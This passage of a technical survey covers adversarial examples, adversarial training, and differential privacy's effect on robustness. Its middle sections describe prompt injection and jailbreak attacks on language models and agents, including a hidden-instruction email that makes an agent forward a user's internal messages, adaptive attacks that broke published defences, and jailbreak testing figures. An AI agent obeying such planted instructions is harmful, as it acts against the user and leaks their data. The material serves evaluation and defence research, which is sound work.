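These correlations do not establish that high dimension causes vulnerability. The sampling starts from noise, which itself varies in all directions. If a slight change to the noise is enough to make a network classify it as a cat, the sample will still be nearly pure noise, and the estimated dimension will be close to the maximum. The dimension and the distance may therefore both measure how easily small changes alter the network's output. The 90% threshold also selects a more exceptional set of images for robust networks than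 for ordinary ones, because robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about real photos, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. To show causation, researchers would have to reduce the dimension directly and find that robustness improves.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

Several of these explanations are compatible. A network may learn fragile patterns because they are in the data, store them in overlapping directions because it has limited space, and respond almost linearly to small changes, so an attacker can combine many such changes. The sets that Salvatore and colleagues measured could then be more a result of these properties than a separate cause.

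The accounts disagree about whether vulnerability requires fragile patterns in the data. Gilmer's spheres and Nakkiran's black and white images contain no patterns that a small change would reverse, but networks trained on them were still vulnerable, because some had too little training data and others had wrong labels. More and cleaner data should fix these failures but not the ones caused by useful but fragile patterns, since more data only confirms that those patterns are useful.

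They also differ on how much extra capacity would help. In the example with two measurements, a robust classifier has to give up real information, so making it larger would not restore the lost accuracy. If the problem is overlap, a larger network could keep the same features further apart. Bereska and colleagues found that large networks gain features under adversarial training, which is consistent with this, but they did not show that the additional features make the networks robust.

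Gilmer and colleagues' geometric argument may also apply poorly to photos. Their attack found no mistakes on spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues estimate that real photos of one class vary in only 10 to 20 dimensions. The attack may have missed some mistakes, and photos are not spheres. But if the estimate is roughly right, adversarial examples for photos probably come more from the many directions that lead away from realistic images than from variation among real photos.

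### Why attacks transfer between models

According to the linear explanation, attacks transfer if models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, because the same pattern of increases and decreases in the input changes all their scores. Transfer can work better in one direction than the other. Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial examples made against an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made against the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

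According to the theory of fragile features, the similarity arises because models trained on the same kind of data find the same useful patterns. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the "wrong" labels dataset, which they had made by attacking a single network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that dataset. Nakkiran's results also fit the theory. A standard attack with r = 8/255 carried over to a newly trained network 52.1% of the time, while the specially built examples, from which other networks could learn almost nothing, carried over only 0.8% of the time.

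In Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, sharing features was not always enough for attacks to transfer from one network to another. When the features in the training data were unrelated to each other, networks that started from different random parameters arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data made certain features occur together in a fixed pattern, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. All these networks were trained to use the same features, so the difference was in how the features' directions overlapped. Many features also occur together in real photos, which may be why separately trained image classifiers share so many weaknesses.

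The accounts based on spheres and on dimension explain transfer less well. They give reasons for every input to be close to some mistake in each model, but two models could have their mistakes in different directions. Transfer requires the same small change to fool both models, so it is evidence that they have learned something in common from their data. Nakkiran's examples show that a model also has weaknesses of its own, which an attacker who practises on a substitute is unlikely to find.

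## How vulnerable are today's systems, and how well do defences hold?

Image classifiers and language models both remain vulnerable in late 2026, although they have become harder to attack. The most robust classifier in a recent comparison still misclassifies a quarter of a standard set of small photos when an attacker can change them slightly. The best-protected language models resist nearly all single attempts to manipulate them, but do much worse against attackers who can adapt and try again. These results all depend on how strong the test attack was.

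### The standard attack on images

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard test attack on images, is a multi-step version of the fast gradient sign method:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within r of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than r away from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
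5. Return to step 2, usually ten times or more.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

x_next = Π(x + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x)).

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, r is 8 and α is 3. If a higher value keeps raising the loss, the pixel goes to 103, then 106, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The other pixels have also changed by then, so a lower value may now raise the loss. If it does, the next step takes the pixel down to 105, whereas the single-step attack would have left it at 108.

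Robust accuracy, as Salvatore and colleagues define it, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly whatever change an attacker makes within r. Nobody can try every change, so researchers run several strong attacks and count the images on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on more images. A common choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes refined versions of PGD and an attack that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack helps to expose gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attacker but the model is still easy to fool by other means. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which methods such as randomized smoothing can provide.

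### Adversarial training and its costs

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, consists of two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with δ no larger than r.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x and y for a training image and its correct label, δ for the attacker's change to the image, and L for the loss. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible while the parameters stay fixed. The outer minimum represents the developer, who looks for parameters that keep these worst-case losses low on average.

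In practice, the developer alternates between the two. For each batch, PGD turns every image into an adversarial example, and an ordinary training step then updates the parameters on these examples. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the network learns to resist the changes PGD finds, but a better attack may find others that fool it.

Apart from any effect on privacy, this defence requires more computing and lowers accuracy. An ordinary training step needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Ten PGD steps add ten more of each, so training takes about 11 times as much computing. Testing is slow for the same reason. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only a quarter of the test images because each adversarial example took dozens of forward and backward passes.

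Papers on robust models seldom report how well an ordinary model does on the same task, so the loss of accuracy is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the data, by Amini and colleagues, has an accuracy of 93.6% on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and 75.28% under attack with r = 8/255. The best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel's data end in 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a different model first on the same leaderboard, so 75.28% may not be the current record.

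Average results are much lower, and the loss of clean accuracy varies with the task:

| Images | Limit r | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.5 in overall length | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
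| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design or, where Bunzel found no published figure for that design, a similar one. With exact matches only, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points. Nearly all the robust models were less accurate than their ordinary counterparts, as Ilyas and colleagues' theory of useful but fragile patterns predicts, but two were more accurate by about 0.4 points.

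Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose we compare the most robust CIFAR-10 model with the best ordinary one, and assume that the ordinary model is wrong on every attacked image, like the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested. The robust model then gives more correct answers overall only if attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. The threshold is lower if a mistake under attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, as it would at a security checkpoint.

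### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the user of a language model tries to make it do something its developer wanted to prevent, such as explain how to make a weapon. In prompt injection, someone else hides an instruction in material the model will process, to make it act against the user's interests.

Prompt injection is most dangerous for agents, models that can take actions such as sending email or running code. Anthropic gives an example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's tests and risks. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as if the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes without choosing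 a particular victim.

Language models are exposed to this because they receive the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any emails or web pages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to obey some parts and treat others only as information. But models learn this distinction from examples and can get it wrong. Database software can avoid the problem by receiving data through a separate channel and never running it as a command. In a language model, the same parameters process every token, and any token can affect what the model does next.

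These attacks have no real equivalent of the limit r, since a hidden instruction can be as long as the attacker likes. Gradients are also less useful, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that one well-known gradient method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. For images, by contrast, simple algorithms find attacks far more reliably than any person could.

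EchoLeak is a documented vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial AI assistant for office work. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, it showed that an attacker could use prompt injection to extract data without any action by the user. The vulnerability alone does not prove that anyone stole data this way.

### Why many published defences failed

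Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences ranged from extra instructions to additional training on known attacks, and most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The researchers built their attacks from existing ideas, adapted them to each defence, and gave them plenty of computing power. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to success, and used the best ones to propose better ones. In some versions another language model wrote the candidates. The researchers also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

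Two of the defences direct the model's attention to what the user wants. Spotlighting puts special markers around trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. As few as 1% of the prompt injections in a standard collection succeeded against them. An automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and people in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Repeating the request helps against attacks that distract the model from it, but an attacker who knows about the defence can look for an attack that works another way.

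A third defence, RPO, adds protective text to the model's instructions. Its developers chose the wording with an automated search that tested candidates against known jailbreaks. This method can make a defence look strong against those jailbreaks and similar ones without making the model harder to attack in new ways. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on RPO succeeded 96% and 98% of the time. They found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these text-based defences and the kinds that worked without them.

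Two common testing methods had hidden such weaknesses. Many researchers tested their defence on a fixed list of old attacks, often ones that had worked against earlier models. Others ran a general-purpose automated attack with a small computing budget and did not adapt it to the defence. The same problem had already occurred in image research, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

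A fair test therefore needs attackers who know how the defence works and can adapt their methods to it. The rule that attackers should be assumed to have this knowledge dates to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, and it avoids relying on a secret that may leak. The attackers also need substantial computing power, and for language models they should include skilled people, since automated attacks still miss much of what people find. Someone should check apparent successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did, because an automatic scorer can wrongly label a harmless answer as harmful. Even if a defence passes, a stronger attack might succeed, as with membership inference.

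Some may object that such tests are too harsh. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defence offers no real security if anyone can overcome it by renting a cluster of processors for a day. Both points are reasonable. A test with few attempts and no adaptation estimates how often today's attacks would work, while a test with a strong adaptive attacker better indicates how long the defence will last once people have a reason to break it.

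### Jailbreaks in government tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. They have eventually succeeded with every model, so a count of successes would not distinguish between them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This matches the roughly 40-fold increase that the UK government announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* in the time needed for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules.

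Protection varies by type of harm and by model. According to Davies, who leads the institute's team of test attackers, getting past the safeguards took 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Models' scores on general ability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Davies attributes the gains to the work companies put into their safeguards.

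More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Hours of expert work will put off casual users, but the work only has to be done once, because anyone who learns of a universal jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it. The institute therefore shares its findings with the companies, which try to fix the problems.

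Claims of jailbreaks outside such tests can be hard to assess. When a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information, SecurityWeek reports. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content. Whether a jailbreak counts as successful depends partly on how harmful the answer is, and in this case Anthropic was judging its own model.

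### Prompt injection in 2026 system cards

Developers now publish success rates for prompt injection along with the number of attempts. Anthropic's September system card includes results from a test that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several model developers. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they worked against several models.

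| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result for another company's model was 9.2% within 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is not quite even because Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have different safeguards. Cross reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections but 97.13% for resisting injections hidden in outside content, so it failed about one in 35 tests of the kind of attack that matters most for agents.

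An attack with a low success rate can still compromise many agents. If a malicious email had a 0.1% chance of working on each agent and reached 10,000 of them, about ten would follow its instructions.

The figures also depend on the collection of attacks. Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, on an earlier version of the same test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. By September the rate was 4.8%, but the test had grown and Anthropic had also switched on filters that pass some requests to an older model.

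Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, is a harder test because it learns from its failures. It makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding tasks, which it has already practised on. Anthropic's September card reports results for two versions of Shade, the newer one trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of tasks with at least one success. The last column shows results with probes added, a safeguard that checks outside content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it.

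| Model, with extended reasoning | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of attempts by the older attacker but only 9% by the newer, stronger one on the same tasks. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and less safe against the newer one, so a weak test can mislead customers even about which system is safer. The probes blocked most of the otherwise successful attempts on three of the four models, but with 200 tries the newer attacker still got through at least once on 35 or more of the 40 tasks.

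Much of Fable 5.1's weakness came from a safeguard against a different kind of misuse. When a filter detects a request that might help with a cyberattack, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the newer test, and every successful attack went through the older model. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though those may have been easier to resist because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks.

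Results for agents that operate a computer through its screen have improved more clearly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In Anthropic's September tests, Shade succeeded in only 2 of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 across 14 tasks. Coding results moved in the opposite direction. Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but later models often failed against the newer version of Shade, so good results in one setting are poor evidence about another.

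Anthropic reports its lowest attack success rates for agents that use a web browser. With its strongest safeguards, which combine the probes with a filter on the agent's actions, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. Without these safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. A similar result in July prompted The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also cites OpenAI's statement that the problem may never be fully solved. The September result for Fable 5.1 does not show that the problem is solved, because the attackers developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the newer one.

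## Does differentially private training make a model easier to fool?

The clipping and noise in DP-SGD are not designed to defend against adversarial examples, and the first experiments found that private models were often easier to fool than ordinary ones. Later work showed that robustness depends heavily on training settings that have no effect on privacy. With well-chosen settings, a private image classifier can withstand attacks as well as an ordinary one, and sometimes better, but a non-private classifier trained on adversarial examples is still more robust than either.

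### The first comparisons

In *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020) trained a small network on the MNIST digits twice, once with SGD and once with DP-SGD. For the private version, they used a clipping limit C of 1 and a noise setting σ of 1.3, which kept ε below 5. They attacked both versions with 40 steps of PGD.

| Limit r (pixels run from 0 to 1) | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, private network |
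|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 96.5% |
| 0.1 | 80.4% | 60.9% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

At r = 0.1, the private network made twice as many mistakes as the ordinary one. The accuracy gap was almost 20 points, compared with 2.6 points on unaltered digits, so the private network's lower starting accuracy cannot explain it. At larger r, the gap closed only because both networks misclassified nearly every digit.

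The researchers also estimated how far each image is from the nearest point at which the network changes its answer. Close to an image the network is roughly linear, so this distance is about

(score of the right label − score of another label) / (size of the gradient of that difference).

For example, if the scores are 5 and 3 and the gradient has length 4, a change of length 0.5 should be enough. Private training shortened the average distance by about 15% on MNIST and 11% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 comparison used these distances rather than accuracy under attack, because the private network was already 11 points less accurate on unaltered photos.

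Corrupting the images without designing an attack had a similar effect, so this evidence does not depend on the quality of an attack. Across 31 kinds of corruption, such as blur and rotation, the ordinary network averaged 90.7% accuracy and the private one 74.7%. With simulated fog, the ordinary network's accuracy was 91.6%, while the private one's fell to 27.0%.

Raising σ made the private network less robust, and so did raising C at first. But once C reached 3, accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method stopped falling as r grew, and levelled off at a higher value for each larger C. Tursynbek and colleagues took this exception as a sign that a model can be both private and robust, perhaps because noisy gradients help training escape poor solutions.

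If accuracy stops falling as r grows, the attack may be too weak. At r = 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no network can be right much more than one time in ten. If a network appears to do better, the attack must be failing to find inputs that would fool it.

### Gradient masking

Boenisch and colleagues trained two small networks on MNIST, one based on LeNet, an early design for reading digits, and one custom. They varied σ from 0 to 3 and C from 1 to 10, and kept the learning rate, which sets the length of each training step, at 0.05. They attacked each model on 1,000 test digits that it had classified correctly, so lower accuracy on unaltered digits did not count against the private models.

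PGD's success rate also levelled off against the custom network when C was 10 and σ was 2 or 3. At r = 0.3, it stopped rising after about ten steps and never reached 100%. The LeNet models showed no plateau, and the ordinary LeNet was harder to fool than any of the private ones.

PGD can miss an adversarial example because it searches only in the direction of the gradient. If a network's score for the right label is so close to one that the computer rounds it to exactly one, the loss and its gradient are both zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, even if a small change to the input would alter the network's answer. This is one way gradient masking arises.

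The researchers therefore added the Boundary Attack, which needs only the model's answers. It starts from an image the model gets wrong and takes random steps along the border between right and wrong answers, keeping those that bring it closer to the original image. The table gives its success rates after 25,000 steps. The limit on the overall length of the change is r. A change of length 1, spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit, would alter each pixel by about 0.036.

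| Training | Custom, r = 1 | Custom, r = 2 | LeNet, r = 1 | LeNet, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD | 19.1% | 83.2% | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Clipping only, C = 1 | 19.5% | 65.2% | 38.0% | 71.3% |
| Clipping only, C = 10 | 17.0% | 71.7% | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 1 | 21.6% | 70.9% | 38.5% | 75.7% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 3 | 26.6% | 77.6% | 41.3% | 81.3% |
| σ = 1.3, C = 5 | 51.3% | 94.2% | 49.7% | 82.1% |
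| σ = 1.3, C = 10 | 86.9% | 99.9% | 57.2% | 89.3% |
| σ = 2, C = 10 | 98.3% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 94.7% |
| σ = 3, C = 10 | 93.6% | 100.0% | 91.5% | 91.8% |

The custom networks in the last two rows, which had seemed to resist PGD, were the easiest of all to fool. They had appeared robust because their gradients were useless to the attacker. This masking makes a model look more robust than it is, so it casts doubt on the favourable results of Tursynbek and colleagues, but not on their finding that other private networks were less robust.

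Private training does not always make a model much easier to fool. With a clipping limit of C = 1, the private custom network was only slightly easier to fool than the ordinary one at r = 1, and both private designs were somewhat harder to fool at r = 2. The harm came from combining noise with a high clipping limit. In the custom network at r = 1 with C = 10, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without noise and 86.9% of the time with noise at σ = 1.3.

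A third attack, by Carlini and Wagner, has no fixed limit on the size of the change and looks for the smallest one that works. It needed changes of length 1.21 to fool the ordinary LeNet every time, but only 0.15 for the private LeNet with σ = 3 and C = 10.

Boenisch and colleagues then looked for settings that would cause masking. They trained three custom networks with σ = 2 and C between 5 and 7, and compared the networks' behaviour with published signs of healthy gradients.

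| What healthy gradients should produce | What happened in the three networks |
|---|---|
| More attack steps raise the success rate | The rate stopped rising after a certain point |
| A larger r raises the success rate | The rate stopped rising after a certain point |
| Attacks that use gradients do better than attacks that do not | The Boundary Attack did as well as PGD or better |
| A direct attack does better than one borrowed from a similar model | Borrowed attacks worked unusually well |
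| An attack with no limit on r always succeeds | It did, but for one network it turned several digits completely black |

Most of the gradients inside these networks were exactly zero, and the rest were extremely large. The Carlini and Wagner attack needed changes of length 1.34, 1.64 and 1.82 to fool them, compared with 1.20 for the ordinary custom network, so a tester who used only that attack would have ranked all three as more robust. All three were less robust against the Boundary Attack, which at r = 1 succeeded on 95.3%, 80.7% and 82.7% of digits, compared with 19.1% for the ordinary network.

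Cresswell cites the paper as showing that DP-SGD raised the success rate of membership inference from 19% to 95%, but the paper contains no membership inference experiments. These figures are the Boundary Attack's success rates, 19.1% against the ordinary custom network and 95.3% against one of the three networks built to show masking. A rate of 19% would also be strange for membership inference, where guessing usually gives 50%. The 95.3% is not typical even as a measure of adversarial robustness, because the researchers chose that network's settings to produce a fault.

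### Attacks that cross between private and ordinary models

Adversarial examples made against an ordinary network fooled private ones more often than the reverse. An attacker can therefore make examples using an ordinary substitute, which is easier to train, and use them against a private network. A private substitute may work even better, because examples made against private networks with C = 1 or C = 3 fooled other private networks more often than examples from the ordinary network did.

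The networks with high clipping limits were the easiest to fool with examples made against other models, but examples made against these networks worked poorly on others. PGD altered connected regions of a digit when it attacked the ordinary network, but when it attacked private networks, its changes looked more like random specks as the training noise increased. Private networks thus seem to share the weaknesses of ordinary ones and to have others that probably come from the noise. Boenisch and colleagues tested only on MNIST, and they do not separate the effect of a shared training method from that of similar settings.

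### Equal privacy, unequal robustness

The four rows of the Boundary Attack table with σ = 1.3 have the same privacy guarantee. The guarantee depends on σ, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on C, because DP-SGD scales the noise in proportion to C. It does not depend on the learning rate either. Yet the attack's success rate against the custom network at r = 1 went from 21.6% to 86.9% across those rows.

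In *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, Bu and Zhang (2022) replied to the earlier studies mainly by arguing that the clipping limit and learning rate affect robustness much more than ε does, and that earlier researchers had chosen both badly. Their main experiment used SimCLR, a network that had already learned general visual features from unlabelled ImageNet photos. They kept those features fixed and trained only a final linear layer on CIFAR-10, with and without privacy. In each case, they compared settings chosen for accuracy on unaltered photos with settings chosen for accuracy under attack. They also tried adversarial training.

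| Training of the final layer | No attack | r = 4/255 | r = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, ε = 2, set for accuracy | 92.87% | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| Private, ε = 2, set for robustness | 89.69% | 68.85% | 39.63% |
| Private, ε = 8, set for accuracy | 93.64% | 28.09% | 0.01% |
| Private, ε = 8, set for robustness | 91.22% | 71.08% | 39.28% |
| Ordinary, set for accuracy | 94.55% | 15.99% | 0.00% |
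| Ordinary, set for robustness | 94.29% | 53.56% | 8.14% |
| Private, ε = 2, adversarial training | 90.46% | 75.56% | 53.61% |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 93.42% | 83.07% | 66.99% |

With the same privacy guarantee (ε = 2), the same network answered 68.85% of inputs correctly under attack when its settings were chosen for robustness, but only 0.16% when they were chosen for accuracy. Loosening the guarantee to ε = 8 with the robust settings added only about two percentage points at a perturbation radius of r = 4/255. A researcher who compared only the models tuned for accuracy would have concluded that private training destroys robustness at ε = 2 but improves it at ε = 8.

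Bu and Zhang recommend a small clipping limit, C, and a large learning rate. Judging by their numbers, only the product of the two seems to matter. If C is shorter than nearly every gradient, clipping shortens nearly all of them to C, and the noise is also proportional to C, so doubling C has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. In one experiment they fixed the length of every gradient at 1 and varied only the learning rate, with ε = 2 and r = 2/255. A rate of 1/64 gave 89.5% accuracy on unaltered photos and 81.0% under attack. At 1/2, accuracy on unaltered photos rose to 92.7%, but accuracy under attack fell to 27.0%.

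The models in the main experiment fit this pattern. The private model tuned for accuracy used a product of 0.4, and the one tuned for robustness used about 0.016. (The appendix also lists a second pair of settings for the robust model, but their product, 0.25, does not fit the measured accuracies.) In ordinary training, raising the learning rate from 1/16 to 2 also lowered accuracy under attack, from 79.6% to 41.8%, and barely changed accuracy on unaltered photos. Long training steps can therefore make a classifier easier to fool even without private training.

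This offers another reading of the results on MNIST. In one step of DP-SGD, the noise moves each parameter by roughly

learning rate × σ × C / batch size.

With the settings of Boenisch and colleagues, σ = 1.3 and C = 10, the noise typically moves a parameter by about 0.05 × 1.3 × 10 / 250 = 0.0026 per step. Random moves partly cancel, so over their 12,000 training steps they would add up to about 0.0026 × √12,000, or 0.28, if nothing pulled the parameter back. With C = 1, the total would be 0.028. Since they kept the learning rate fixed, a higher C added noise to the finished model without adding privacy. Much of the damage in the lower rows of their table may come from keeping the learning rate fixed as C rose. A developer can reduce this noise by lowering C or the learning rate, though the model will learn more slowly.

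Searching for good settings also weakens the privacy guarantee, because each trial run is another computation on the private records. The developer can avoid this by tuning the settings on public data, where that is possible.

### Why clipping might help

Bu and Zhang also give a theoretical reason why private training could improve robustness. They consider two classes of equal size, one of which varies more than the other. In the simplest case, there is a single measurement, which averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.8 in the positive class and −1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the negative class. The classifier only has to choose a threshold.

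The most accurate threshold, about −0.5, misclassifies 1.8% of cases. It is close to the compact negative class because the positive class spreads further. If an attacker can shift every measurement by 0.2 in the harmful direction, the error rate rises to 5.9%, since many negative cases sit just below the threshold. A threshold of −0.4 misclassifies 2.1% of unaltered cases, but only 4.5% under the same attack.

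Ordinary training moves towards −0.5 because the badly misclassified cases, which have the largest gradients, come mostly from the more varied class. Very tight clipping makes every case's gradient the same size, so the gradients from two equally large classes cancel and training can settle at −0.4.

The theorem shows that such a private classifier is the most robust linear classifier against attacks of some size, if its threshold lies on the right side of the most accurate one. It does not show that training usually puts the threshold there, or that the attack size matters in practice. The argument also doesn't rely on the noise. A developer who wants this benefit can clip gradients without adding noise, and clipping alone gave similar thresholds in Bu and Zhang's simulation.

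### How far the favourable results go

The SimCLR models show no obvious sign of gradient masking. Multi-step attacks did slightly better than the single-step one, and doubling r from 8/255 to 16/255 cut the accuracy of the robust private model at ε = 2 from 39.63% to 1.20%. Models with masked gradients tend not to show either pattern. However, all of Bu and Zhang's attacks use gradients, which is a weakness given what happened on MNIST, and a gradient-free attack would have made the case against masking stronger.

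Bu and Zhang searched for the best combination of clipping limit and learning rate for the private models, but only for the best learning rate for the ordinary ones. Part of the private models' 15-point lead at r = 4/255 may therefore be due to clipping, which ordinary training could also use. They also describe private models as Pareto optimal, meaning that no model can be better on unaltered photos without being worse under attack. This holds only against models without adversarial training. In their table, the ordinary model with adversarial training beats the robust private ones on both measures. Adding adversarial training to private training helps, but at ε = 2 the private model still trails the ordinary one with adversarial training by 7.5 points at r = 4/255 and 13 points at r = 8/255.

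Results are mixed when private training covers a whole network instead of its last layer. On Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, a private network with ε = 2 scored 85.95% on unaltered images and 67.13% under a strong version of PGD with r = 4/255. The ordinary network scored 89.75% and 53.41%. The private network was more accurate under attack with settings chosen for accuracy, not robustness, but again there was no gradient-free test.

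Bu and Zhang trained two larger networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of photos of celebrities' faces. At r = 2/255, the ordinary ResNet18 kept an accuracy of 1.19% and its private versions between 0.47% and 1.26%. At 4/255, all were at or near zero. Bu and Zhang describe the private networks as almost as robust as the ordinary ones, but accuracies this low cannot show whether private training affects robustness. They also did not search carefully for robust settings in this experiment, so it does not rule out such settings for large networks.

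### A theory of how the noise does harm

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) return to the view that DP-SGD harms robustness and try to explain why. They analyse a small network that takes images made of two patches, one containing a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random background. Some of these features are common within a class and others are rare.

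The central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio,

F = (length of the feature) / σₙ,

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. If one group of images has a feature of length 4 and another a feature of length 0.5, and σₙ is 0.1, the ratios are 40 and 5. The theorem on unaltered images includes an error term proportional to 1/F, which is eight times larger for the weaker feature, before allowing for clipping and the size of each group. The noise therefore does most damage to patterns that are faint or rare, which also leads to unequal accuracy across groups of people.

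Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, reached a compatible result for a similar network. They proved that private training can need a higher ratio of feature strength to background strength than ordinary training to learn the feature. Part of their condition requires the product of this ratio, the number of training examples and ε to be large enough, so halving ε means doubling either the number of examples or the ratio. Their theorem concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs, and they leave out clipping.

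For attacks, Xu and Chen prove that the loss under attack is at most the bound for unaltered images plus a constant times

[ T·C/m + √(T·d)·σₙ/m + √d·σ₀ ] × r × d^(1 − 1/p).

Here T is the number of training steps, m the number of neurons per class, d the number of inputs in a patch and σ₀ the spread of the starting parameters. The exponent p sets how r is measured, with p = 2 for overall length and p = ∞ for the largest change to any single input.

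The terms in square brackets limit how large the parameters can become. Over T steps, clipped gradients can add up to T·C if they all point the same way. Noise has no preferred direction, so it grows only with √T. The last term comes from the network's initial parameters. An attacker who changes the values entering a neuron can shift their weighted sum by at most the length of the neuron's parameter vector times the length of the change, so larger parameters allow a larger shift. This is the same linear argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made, with DP noise as one source of weights that respond to the attacker's change but carry no information about the class.

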